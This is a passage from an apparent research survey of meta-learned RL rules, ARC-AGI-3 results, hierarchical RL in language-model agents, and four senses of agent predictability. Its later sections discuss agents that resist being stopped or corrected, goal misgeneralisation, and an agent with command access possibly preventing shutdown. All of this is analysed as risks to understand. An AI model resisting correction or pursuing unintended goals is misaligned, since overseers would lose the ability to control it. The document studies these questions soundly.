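Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind scaled up the idea in DiscoRL. A neural network, the "teacher", takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for what the agent should do and predict. The agent then updates its own network towards those targets. Many agents learn from the same teacher in different games. The researchers calculate how a small change to the teacher would have altered the agents' performance, then adjust the teacher to improve it. After this discovery phase, they freeze the teacher and use it to train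 new agents from scratch.

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of environments. They then added those collections to the discovery phase to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three more games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that a larger and more varied set of environments produced a better rule.

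DiscoRL's transfer reaches further than AdA's in one respect, because the new agents can have completely different observations and actions. But it is much slower. Each new agent starts with no knowledge of its game, and during DiscoRL's discovery phase agents trained for 20 million to 200 million steps. DiscoRL shows that a way of learning can carry over to new problems, but it gives little evidence about whether an agent can adapt within a few attempts.

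In November 2026, two studies tested such rules under less familiar conditions. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used DiscoRL's procedure but replaced the human-designed games with 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games. On four new games from the same generator, it closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, an early deep-learning agent. It scored below DQN on all six human-designed games. In LunarLander, for example, its agents averaged 47 points, compared with 188 for DQN.

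So the rule worked well on games from the family used to discover it, but much less well on others. Gaspard could not tell whether this was because the random games were too alike or because the discovery phase was too short. That phase used about 225 million steps, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57, and Gaspard ran it only once.

The same experiments show that a strong learned rule's performance may also depend on the conditions in which researchers use it. Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six human-designed games, although its discovery phase had included Atari. Gaspard's agents used small networks and trained for only four million steps, and on Atari they received the contents of the console's memory instead of images.

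*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning, which DiscoRL's discovery phase had not included. Luo and Li measured each team before and after training, then swapped the trained and untrained versions of each member. In a short navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07 after training. But when the trained Disco103 agent was paired with its untrained partner, the return was 0.12 lower than when both were untrained. Almost all the apparent progress came from the partner's improvement and from habits that worked only for that pair.

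With eight times as much training, however, Disco103 achieved a slightly higher team return than MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method for training teams, and its return with unfamiliar partners was also higher. But the return gives partial credit for getting close to the targets. The Disco103 teams had every member on target in only 68% of episodes, and in 46% with unfamiliar partners, while MAPPO teams managed about 95% in both cases. In the cooking game Overcooked, Disco103 did better with unfamiliar partners, scoring 9.96 to MAPPO's 2.99. Whether the learned rule transfers to teamwork therefore depends on the task, the length of training and the measure.

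### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known current test of adaptation is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games with no stated rules or goals. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games to reward learning on the spot, exploring efficiently and setting one's own goals. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*.

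Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the adapted setup, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

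These models clearly adapt to unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra worked out how each game behaved and recorded each game's rules in its own shorthand. The kind of training that gave it this ability is much less clear.

Part of the difficulty is that the setup affects scores so much. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that it can reuse earlier work. The same model gained 37 points from this change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra had already reached 62.7% without the adaptations, so Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) goes too far in crediting the setup, or "harness". However, the adapted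 score does measure the model and its memory together, and in-context adaptation takes place in that memory.

Outsiders also know little about how OpenAI built the model, as Marcus (2026) complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Several kinds of training could have led to the same score. OpenAI may have trained its models over linked attempts, as in LaMer and ORBIT, but ordinary reinforcement learning on long tasks with hidden rules also rewards a model for working out the rules early, because it can use them later in the same episode. Pretraining or practice on similar games might also have taught the model much of what it needed. A different design can also produce good results. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone award of 2026 with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code, and later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

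Measuring how much meta-RL contributes requires training two copies of a model on the same tasks and giving only one of them credit across attempts. Lin and colleagues did this with an eight-billion-parameter model, but there is no such comparison for the ARC-AGI-3 scores. It is also unclear how far OpenAI's models had to generalise to reach those scores. The test games were new, but outside observers don't know what the models had practised, so they cannot tell how much the games differed from the training tasks.

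## Sub-policies inside pretrained sequence models

Pretraining may also be a good source of sub-policies. Option-critic and similar agents had to discover theirs from reward, and their options often collapsed. A model that learns to predict other agents' next actions trains on many examples of agents pursuing subgoals from start to finish, so it might come to represent those subgoals without any reward. Researchers have tried two ways to build hierarchical agents on such models. One is to find subgoals in the model's internal activity and steer the model through them. The other is to have a language model write down its subgoal before it acts.

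### Familiar subgoals in a new order

Yang and colleagues point out that when a language model writes text, all the randomness comes from its choice of tokens. Reinforcement learning therefore explores by varying those choices one at a time, which is a poor way to find a solution made of long stretches of familiar behaviour in an unfamiliar order.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) built a small version of this problem in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. An agent on a seven-by-seven grid has to step on coloured squares in the right order while avoiding four walls. The eight colours form four fixed pairs, A, B, C and D, and each pair is a subgoal. Each training task is a sequence of three pairs, such as A–C–B, while the test task is A–B–C–D–A–B. None of the five transitions in the test sequence occurs in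 any of the 16 training tasks. The agent can't see the required order. It earns a reward of 1 for completing the whole sequence, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode with no reward.

In a second environment, a simulated ant walks to coloured areas by controlling the torque on its eight joints. It trains on sequences of three colours and must then complete a sequence of four, again with only transitions between colours that did not appear in training.

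Kobayashi and colleagues recorded expert agents performing the training tasks. The recordings contain observations and actions, but no rewards or subgoal labels. They trained a six-layer transformer on the grid recordings and a recurrent network on the ant recordings. Both models learned to predict the expert's next action and, as a secondary aim, the next observation. When the models acted by sampling from their own predictions, they mostly reproduced sequences like those in the recordings, and they completed the test task only about once in a million attempts.

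### Reading the subgoal

At each step, the transformer represents its inputs so far as a list of numbers, 256 in this case. Each layer computes a new list from the current one and adds it to the current one. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. Because layers add to the total rather than replace it, later layers can still use the output of earlier ones. The ant's network has the same layout.

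A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that tests whether some fact can be read from the residual stream. For each possible subgoal *g*, it computes a weighted sum of the 256 numbers, then turns the sums into probabilities:

$$p(g \mid e_t) = \text{softmax}(W e_t)_g$$

Here e_t is the residual stream at step *t*, W holds the weights, and softmax converts the results to positive numbers that sum to 1. The researchers train W on recordings with labelled subgoals and leave the model unchanged. A probe this simple can do very little computation of its own, so if it succeeds, the model has probably already done most of the computation needed to identify the subgoal.

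On the grid, the probes were right about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% of the time from around the middle. Guessing among the four subgoals would give about 25%. Some errors are unavoidable because the first moves towards one square are often also the first moves towards another, so the subgoal can't be identified reliably at the start. The probes gave more probability to the correct subgoal as the expert got further along its route, which is consistent with the model inferring the subgoal gradually from behaviour.

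### Steering with a matrix

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To find out whether the subgoal affects behaviour, Kobayashi and colleagues changed the residual stream while the model was acting:

$$e \leftarrow e + U e$$

The matrix U is a *controller*. Its effect on the model depends on what is already in the stream, whereas adding a fixed list of numbers would push the model in the same direction every time. Suppose the stream had only two numbers and U added half of the first to the second. Then (2, 1) would become (2, 2), and (4, 1) would become (4, 3). A single controller can therefore have different effects in different places, which it needs to guide the agent to a square from anywhere on the grid.

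Kobayashi and colleagues froze the model's weights and used labelled recordings to train one controller for each subgoal. They adjusted each controller's matrix U so that the model predicted as accurately as possible the actions of an expert pursuing that subgoal. They then switched the controllers on by hand in the order that the test task required. The model completed the task at a high rate, although neither it nor the controllers had trained on those transitions between subgoals. A single matrix can hardly plan a route around walls, so most of the skill must already have been in the model. The model has sub-policies in the sense that changing one internal variable changes what it does over many following steps.

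Controllers worked best in the middle of the network, whereas probes also worked well in most of the later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the later layers turn the subgoal into individual actions. A probe can therefore easily read a subgoal in layers where a controller can no longer change it effectively.

### Finding controllers without labels

The labels for these experiments came from the people who designed the tasks, and in most real problems nobody has them. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to discover both the controllers and the right times to switch between them. At each step it does the following:

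1. An encoder proposes a new code z̃, a list of eight numbers.
2. A switch outputs a value β between 0 and 1, which determines how far the new code replaces the old one.
3. A decoder turns the resulting code into a controller U, which steers the frozen base model.

The second step uses the rule

$$z_t = \beta_t\, \tilde{z}_t + (1-\beta_t)\, z_{t-1}$$

The old code stays active while β is 0, and the new code replaces it when β is 1. The switch therefore functions as an option's termination condition.

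During training, the encoder is given the whole recording, because an expert's first moves don't reveal its subgoal. The switch is given only the past, so it can still be used when the agent is acting and the future is unknown. Training minimises the error in predicting the expert's actions plus a penalty on how much information the proposed codes carry. This penalty encourages the metacontroller to switch rarely, because new proposals have no effect while β is 0, so the encoder can avoid the penalty by proposing pure noise. Switching to a useful new code is penalised because that code has to carry information.

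The switch values ended up close to either 0 or 1. In both environments, they rose to 1 almost exactly when the expert moved on to its next subgoal. Option-critic needed a deliberation cost to keep its options from getting shorter, but the metacontroller had no direct penalty for switching.

To test whether the codes worked in new situations, Kobayashi and colleagues took codes that had been active when the ant reached a particular colour and inserted them elsewhere. On new layouts, inserting a code at step 30 raised the ant's rate of reaching the intended colour from 23% to 36%. For one transition missing from the recordings, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes therefore have some effect in new situations, but they work far from reliably, perhaps partly because they came from random sampling, which is noisy.

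Freezing the base model was essential. When the base model and metacontroller trained together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start, so a single code covered the whole task and there were no separate sub-policies to recombine.

### Internal RL

Once the metacontroller has learned its codes, the agent can use them for reinforcement learning, which Kobayashi and colleagues call *internal RL*. They replace the encoder, which relies on future parts of the sequence, with a new policy that picks a code based on the residual stream so far. The base model, the decoder and the switch stay frozen. After the policy picks a code, the base model chooses actions under the corresponding controller until the switch triggers the choice of another code. In effect, the agent starts with a set of options and only has to learn the high-level policy.

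An idealised calculation shows why this helps with exploration. If every random code reliably sent the agent to one of the four subgoals on the grid, a random sequence of six codes would be correct once in 4⁶, or 4,096, attempts. Internal RL used 1,024 attempts per update, so about one batch in four would contain a success. If only one attempt in a million succeeded, about one batch in a thousand would contain a success. The agent learns nothing from a batch with no successes, just as GRPO learns nothing from a group of failures.

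Internal RL also makes credit assignment easier. Suppose the policy picks each code by adding random noise ε to a preferred code μ. With a single reward *R* at the end and *M* codes in the episode, the policy's parameters φ move in the direction

$$R \sum_{m=1}^{M} \epsilon_m \nabla_\phi\, \mu(s_m)$$

where s_m is what the policy has observed when it makes choice *m*. After a success, each preferred code moves towards the code that the agent actually used. On the grid, an ideal run would involve six such choices, while an episode can last up to 100 steps. If the agent instead learned from the probability of every single action, each step would add noise to the update.

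Kobayashi and colleagues compared internal RL with ordinary fine-tuning of the same base model with a variant of GRPO. They also tested CompILE, a hierarchical method from 2019 that learns to divide unlabelled recordings into segments but does not use the internal activity of a pretrained model. Each method had a million episodes to learn the test task.

| Method | Result on the test tasks |
|---|---|
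| Ordinary fine-tuning | About one success per million attempts at the start; did not learn |
| CompILE | Stayed close to zero |
| Internal RL with a base model trained alongside the metacontroller | Stayed close to zero |
| Internal RL with a new code at every step | Relatively high success at the start; did not learn |
| Full internal RL | Highest success at the start; rose to a high rate |

Kobayashi and colleagues report the final success rates only as curves. They also scale the ant's results by the performance of the expert, which completed the test task in 70% of attempts, so an ant that matches the expert receives the full score.

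The version with a new code at every step found some successes but failed to build on them. This suggests that longer sub-policies help with credit assignment as well as exploration. Nachum and colleagues had attributed most of the benefit of hierarchy to exploration. However, the Google comparison didn't include an equivalent of Nachum's shadow agent, an ordinary learner that trained partly on a hierarchical agent's experience. Ordinary fine-tuning might do much better if it could learn from the successes that internal RL finds.

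The tasks also suited the method unusually well. The designers built every task from a few reusable subgoals, and the recordings showed experts pursuing those subgoals. Each environment had only one test task, which put the same subgoals in a new order. Most real problems don't divide so neatly, and some will need a subgoal that never appeared in the training data. The metacontroller did worse when the recordings were noisy, although the base model tolerated noise well.

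The million episodes do not include the metacontroller's training, which on the grid used 64,000 batches of 512 recorded sequences, or about 33 million sequences. Ordinary fine-tuning had no such stage. A full account of the training used would include this stage, although more imitation might not have helped ordinary fine-tuning, since the recordings lacked the transitions it needed. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because the setting was so controlled. They suggest language-model reasoning as a promising next step, but they tested only small models they had trained from scratch.

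### Subgoals written as text

A language model can state its subgoal in words, so researchers don't have to look for it in the residual stream. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a single model write three things on every turn: whether to keep or switch its subgoal, the subgoal itself, and an action. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the model might first aim to find the cup, then to clean it, then to put it away. When it decides to keep its subgoal, it copies the old one.

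Unlike GRPO, HiPER gives each of the three decisions its own credit. An action gets credit for improving the expected return under the current subgoal. A subgoal gets credit for the rewards collected while it was in force, plus the estimated value of the situation in which it ended. The decision to keep or switch gets

$$A_{\text{switch}} = (q - \beta)\,(V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}})$$

Here *q* is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it kept the old subgoal, and β is the probability it had given to switching. V_new is the estimated value of choosing a new subgoal, and V_old is the estimated value of continuing with the old one. If these values are 0.7 and 0.5 and β is 0.4, switching gives +0.12 and keeping gives −0.08. Option-critic makes a similar comparison, but if its high-level policy always picks the best option, continuing can never have a higher estimated value than choosing again.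 In HiPER it can, because V_new is the average value of a new subgoal.

In tests by Peng and colleagues, HiPER with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks. GiGPO, the strongest method without a hierarchy, reached 90.8% and 75.2%. HiPER also learned faster. On ALFWorld it passed 80% success after about 50 updates, compared with about 140 for GRPO and for PPO, a standard method that HiPER builds on.

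Part of this gain comes from asking the model for a subgoal. Peng and colleagues gave the other methods HiPER's output format but left their credit assignment unchanged. The table shows ALFWorld success rates, in percent, for a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training method | Usual format | HiPER's format |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
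| HiPER | – | 95.3 |

The format raised PPO's score by 13 points, and HiPER's credit assignment added another 14. The format did not improve GRPO's score. For GiGPO, it closed about half of the gap to HiPER. On chores that involve two objects, which depend heavily on doing things in sequence, GiGPO with the format scored 92.9%, slightly above HiPER's 91.3%. These scores are averages over three training runs, so small differences mean little.

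An agent can also learn from subgoals supplied by a language model and then run without that model. In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) had a language model write a program that divides recorded games of TextCraft into subgoals, then trained a small manager and worker on the divided games. These succeeded in 56% of tasks, compared with 52% for an agent that consults a language model throughout, and took 3 seconds per game instead of 164. However, the subgoals were harder for people to interpret.

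### Subgoals that last one turn

Models don't always keep to the subgoals they write down. Peng and colleagues reported that their agents switched subgoals often early in training, then settled into keeping them for several turns. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained with HiPER. By the end of training, on 55% of all turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop, the model was replacing a subgoal that had lasted only one turn, the same shrinking long seen with options.

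Their remedy, STAC, resembles the deliberation cost. It subtracts 0.1 from the credit for switching if the subgoal has lasted only one turn, and 0.1 from the credit for keeping a subgoal that has lasted at least eight turns. Subgoals then lasted about four turns on average in ALFWorld and three in WebShop. Success rose from 83.3% to 91.4% in ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% in WebShop. The gains were larger with Llama-3.2-1B, whose ALFWorld success rose from 28.6% to 52.1%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Peng and colleagues had used, the gain was only about 4 points.

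As with the deliberation cost, more commitment does not always improve performance. Quadrupling the penalty in ALFWorld cut one-turn replacements from 7% of turns to 2%, but success fell from 91.4% to 87.5%. Without any penalty, HiPER still scored well above GiGPO's 59.1%, even though most of its turns replaced a one-turn subgoal, so its advantage can't depend entirely on subgoals that last. Similarly, Liu and Jing found that extra options helped in the four-room grid even when each ran for a single step.

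### Procedures first, then planning

A language model may also develop a kind of hierarchy without being designed to. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied models learning to solve mathematics problems. They divided each solution into *planning tokens*, which belong to phrases such as "let's try a different approach", and *execution tokens*, which are all the others, including calculations.

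To find planning phrases automatically, they collected sequences of three to five tokens from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They reasoned that a planning phrase is useful for many problems, unlike a calculation specific to one.

Training went through two overlapping phases. At first, the models quickly became more confident about execution tokens as they learned to calculate and format answers reliably. Then their planning phrases became more varied, while the steps following any given phrase stayed about as varied as before. Accuracy and solution length rose along with the variety of planning phrases. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o classified the models' mistakes, and strategic errors declined more than other errors.

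The first phase was short or absent in stronger models, which presumably had little procedure left to learn. The second phase is harder to interpret, because accuracy and varied planning could rise together without one causing the other. A model can also write "let's try a different approach" and then continue with the same one. Unlike Kobayashi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues did not test how changing an internal variable affects behaviour, so their result shows that tokens play different roles, but not that the model contains sub-policies.

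They did test the idea indirectly, with a training method called HICRA (hierarchy-aware credit assignment). It starts from GRPO's score *A* for an attempt, here the reward minus the group's mean, and changes it for planning tokens only:

$$A^{\text{HICRA}} = A + 0.2\,|A|$$

Training rewards planning tokens more in successful attempts and penalises them less in failed ones. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its planning tokens get an advantage of 1.05 instead of 0.875, and those in the failed attempts get −0.10 instead of −0.125.

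With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HICRA scored 65.1% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with GRPO's 60.0%, and it also beat GRPO on four of five other tests. With Llama-3.1-8B, it made small gains on four tests and had small losses on two. With Qwen2.5-7B, HICRA beat GRPO on all six tests, but ORZ, an existing training recipe, matched HICRA on four and beat it on a fifth. The evidence for giving planning extra credit is therefore modest and limited to mathematics and visual reasoning. Zhang expects the distinction between planning and execution to matter even more for agents that act over many turns.

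Execution tokens are far more common than planning tokens, so a model's average uncertainty about the next token falls as it masters routine steps. Over the same period, its choice of strategy can become more varied. An observer who tracked only the average would then conclude that the model was becoming more predictable, even as its strategy became harder to guess.

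## What it means for an agent to be predictable

An agent can become more predictable in one sense and less predictable in another. People who disagree about whether advanced agents will be predictable are often asking different questions, and answering one may not help much in answering the others. This section distinguishes four of these questions and names each one.

| Term | Question |
|---|---|
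| Action predictability | What will the agent do next? |
| Success predictability | Will it succeed at this task? |
| Goal predictability | What will it pursue in a situation it has not met before? |
| Correction predictability | How will it respond when someone stops it, overrules it or tries to change its behaviour? |

### The next action

The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If an agent chooses action *a* with probability p(a), the entropy of the choice in bits is

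$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

This is 0 when the observer is certain what the agent will do. The *entropy rate* is the average uncertainty per step over a long run:

$$\bar{h} = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} H(X_1, \dots, X_T)$$

Here X_t is what the observer tries to predict at step *t*, such as the agent's action or the state it reaches. Each step adds only the uncertainty that remains after the observer accounts for the earlier steps.

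An agent that chooses uniformly among four actions at every step has an entropy rate of 2 bits per step. Suppose it instead chooses uniformly among four options, each a fixed sequence of ten actions. An observer who knows the options needs only 2 bits to identify all ten actions, so the entropy rate is 0.2 bits per step.

That tenfold reduction depends on the observer knowing the options. It is also an average, so it doesn't show when the uncertainty arises. If the four options begin with different actions, the observer can't predict the first step of each option, which may be the most important one, but can predict the other nine after seeing it.

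An agent with memory can look random to one observer and completely predictable to another. In the two-armed bandit, an observer who sees the stay-or-switch agent's first pull but not its result cannot tell whether the agent will stay, so the second pull carries 1 bit of uncertainty. An observer who also sees whether the first pull earned a reward can predict the second with certainty. The agent makes each later pull on the better arm with probability 0.9, so even an observer who never sees a reward can soon infer which arm is better, and the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits per pull.

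Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent no reason to be easy to predict. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, proposed a method called Predictability-Aware RL, which subtracts a penalty from the return:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] - k\,\bar{h}(\pi)$$

The designer chooses *k*, which sets how much return the agent should give up for a lower entropy rate. Suppose the cleaning robot can take a direct route through a busy room, with a return of 0.59 and an entropy rate of 0.5 bits per step, or a quiet detour, with a return of 0.48 and an entropy rate of zero. If *k* is 0.1, the direct route scores 0.54 and the robot takes it. If *k* is 0.3, the direct route scores 0.44 and the robot takes the detour.

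In a simulated highway, agents trained with the penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking. With *k* set to 1, they earned about 0.71 reward per step, compared with about 0.77 for PPO, but their total reward per episode was higher (20.9 compared with 18.9) because episodes lasted longer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimated the entropy rate from a learned model's errors in predicting the next state, and the typical squared error roughly halved. The penalty did not always make the agents more cautious. In a roundabout, they learned to drive through at a constant high speed, because the roundabout was the main source of complexity and leaving quickly reduced it.

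The training penalty covers only the randomness in how the environment responds to each action, because the agent's own randomness is awkward to penalise directly. In a deterministic environment, the penalty is therefore zero for every policy, including one that moves at random. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that there is always a deterministic policy that minimises the penalty, and that any such policy also minimises the true entropy rate. However, training isn't guaranteed to find one. They do not claim that every agent should be predictable in this sense.

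### Success or failure

A passenger in a self-driving car may not care which lane it takes, provided that it arrives safely. Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, therefore define predictability by how well an observer can forecast *validity*, meaning a result such as success or safety. Let *v* be 1 if the system succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p̂ be the forecast probability of success. With squared error as the measure of a bad forecast, a system's unpredictability is

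$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p} - v)^2\right]$$

The set F contains the forecasting methods that the observer can use, given limits on data, computing power and so on. Unpredictability is the error of the best method in F. A pattern that none of these methods can find doesn't make the system more predictable.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six self-driving cars that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One has trouble on winding roads, another in fog, and two in combinations of both. The other two fail in no simple pattern. If each trip either succeeded or failed, a forecaster who knew only the average would have an expected squared error of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23, for every car. For the car that has trouble on winding roads, the forecaster could remove most of that error by looking at a map, and the owner could use the car safely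 on straight roads. Zhou and colleagues call the conditions in which a system will predictably work its *validity envelope*.

Even in the two-armed bandit, information can help predict an agent's next action without helping predict its success. Seeing whether the first pull was rewarded tells an observer exactly which arm the stay-or-switch agent will pull next. But the second pull is rewarded with probability 0.82 either way, so the best forecast of success stays the same and its expected error remains about 0.15.

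Current language-model agents show a similar split. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks: GAIA, which involves web research and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. Its consistency score on a task was (2p − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

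Consistency was low for every model. The agents tended to use the same types of action on each run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

They also asked each agent, after it had finished, how confident it was that it had succeeded. In recent models, this confidence matched the actual success rate more closely. However, a perfectly calibrated agent can still give its user no idea which results to check, for example if it succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence. The agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it.

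### The goal in a new situation

During training, a cleaning robot always finds its charger in the top-right corner. An observer can fully predict its moves and its success, but can't tell whether it is heading for the charger or for the corner, because the two aims lead to different behaviour only when someone moves the charger. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

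Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its goal is for patients to get better, and it has learned exactly how often each treatment works. An observer has seen all of this data. The AI then starts to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The paper constructs two models of the disease that both fit everything observed so far but give different predictions for these new patients.

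| Patients | Chance of a good outcome with treatment 0 | With treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will give the new patients treatment 1 if it has learned the first model and treatment 0 if it has learned the second. We can't tell which model it has learned by watching it treat the original patients, no matter how long we watch.

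Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Even weak predictability would be useful if the decision ruled out were the dangerous one. They derive the exact conditions for weak predictability when the observer knows what has changed. Roughly, the observer can predict more if the new circumstances were already common in training, or if the agent has also worked in other environments. If the observer knows that something has changed but not how, they cannot use past behaviour to rule out any decision.

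These results assume that the agent maximises a goal the observer can measure. If it has instead learned a proxy for that goal, such as its own idea of what a healthy patient looks like, the observer can still draw weaker conclusions as long as the proxy is known to track the real goal closely. Without such a link, the observer again can't rule anything out from past behaviour.

### The response to correction

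Zhou and colleagues define control of an AI system as the ability to stop it, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time. Whether an agent will accept such control is a separate question from whether it will do its task well.

Two bandit agents with the same goal can respond differently when an overseer withholds reward to make them leave the arm they are pulling. The stay-or-switch agent changes arms after one unrewarded pull. An agent that tallies all its evidence may take much longer. If rewards have outnumbered failures on that arm by ten, it changes only after eleven failures in a row. An overseer who had only seen the agents succeed would not know how long each would keep pulling an arm that had stopped paying out.

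### A chess engine

An agent can be predictable in some of the four ways but not others, as when a strong chess engine plays an amateur. The amateur cannot predict the engine's moves, since anyone who could do so could play as well as the engine by making the same moves, but can easily predict that the engine will win. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, a system that always succeeds has zero unpredictability, because a forecaster can predict success every time. The same is true of a system that always fails, so they want designers to weigh predictability against performance instead of maximising predictability alone.

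The engine's goal is also clear, because its designers built it to seek winning positions, and it will do so even from positions that nobody has seen before. It is also easy to correct, because it can only make chess moves and so cannot stop a person from closing the program. This last kind of predictability comes from the engine's narrow range of actions and may not carry over to an agent that can run commands on a computer.

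The engine's moves are unpredictable only to some observers. If it runs without randomness, someone with a copy and the same settings can predict every move by running the same search. The result of a game is much harder to predict when the opponent is an equally strong engine than when it is a weaker player.

### What competence implies

Forecasting whether an agent will succeed would be easier if an observer could find out what the agent knows about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a *world model*, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. This holds whatever the agent's design, and even if nobody trained it to predict anything.

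The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time and then swings shut. The robot can aim for "at most *k* of the next ten pushes open the door" or for "more than *k* do". A competent robot picks "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 or lower and "at most *k*" when *k* is 7 or higher. The switching point shows that the door opens on about 70% of pushes. Repeating this for every action in every state produces a complete model of the environment.

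The accuracy of this model depends on how capable the agent is. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle, and suppose that it always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the error in the estimate P̂ is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With *P* at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. An agent that aims only at immediate results does not need to contain a world model. Nayebi's *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (November 2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which can control a room's temperature just by comparing the current reading with a set point.

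The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the agent sees the whole state, acts without randomness and does reasonably well on every goal the proof uses. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues found that the last assumption mattered less than the proof suggests. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved with longer goals at about the predicted rate.

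In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) then relaxed all three assumptions. The agent may act at random, see only part of its environment and do badly on some tasks, as long as it does well on average. When part of the state is hidden, two histories can lead to the same current observation but call for opposite choices. An agent that does not remember the difference must choose badly in at least one of them. In the two-armed bandit, for example, an agent that forgets the result of its first pull loses 39% of the reward it could expect from its second, so an agent that performs well must remember that result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the original theorem and finds that less general agents already contain enough information to recover a model.

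These results help most with success predictability. An observer could extract the agent's world model and use it to check whether a plan is likely to work, even in an environment that people don't know how to model. The model would also become more accurate as the agent became more capable. Richens and colleagues suggest this as a way to check that plans are safe, although nobody has yet shown that their procedure scales to complex environments. Their theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

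The procedure helps much less with goal predictability, because it gives the agent a goal and assumes that the agent pursues it. An observer worried about the agent's goals cannot make that assumption. The procedure also would not settle the case of the medical AI, because it recovers only how often each treatment works for the original patients, and the two models of the disease agree on those probabilities. Nayebi notes a related limit, which is that the theorems show only that an agent must keep track of distinctions that its tasks test.

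### Feeling able to predict

Users usually judge an agent's predictability by impression rather than by measurement. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire for this impression, which asks users how far they agree with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give."

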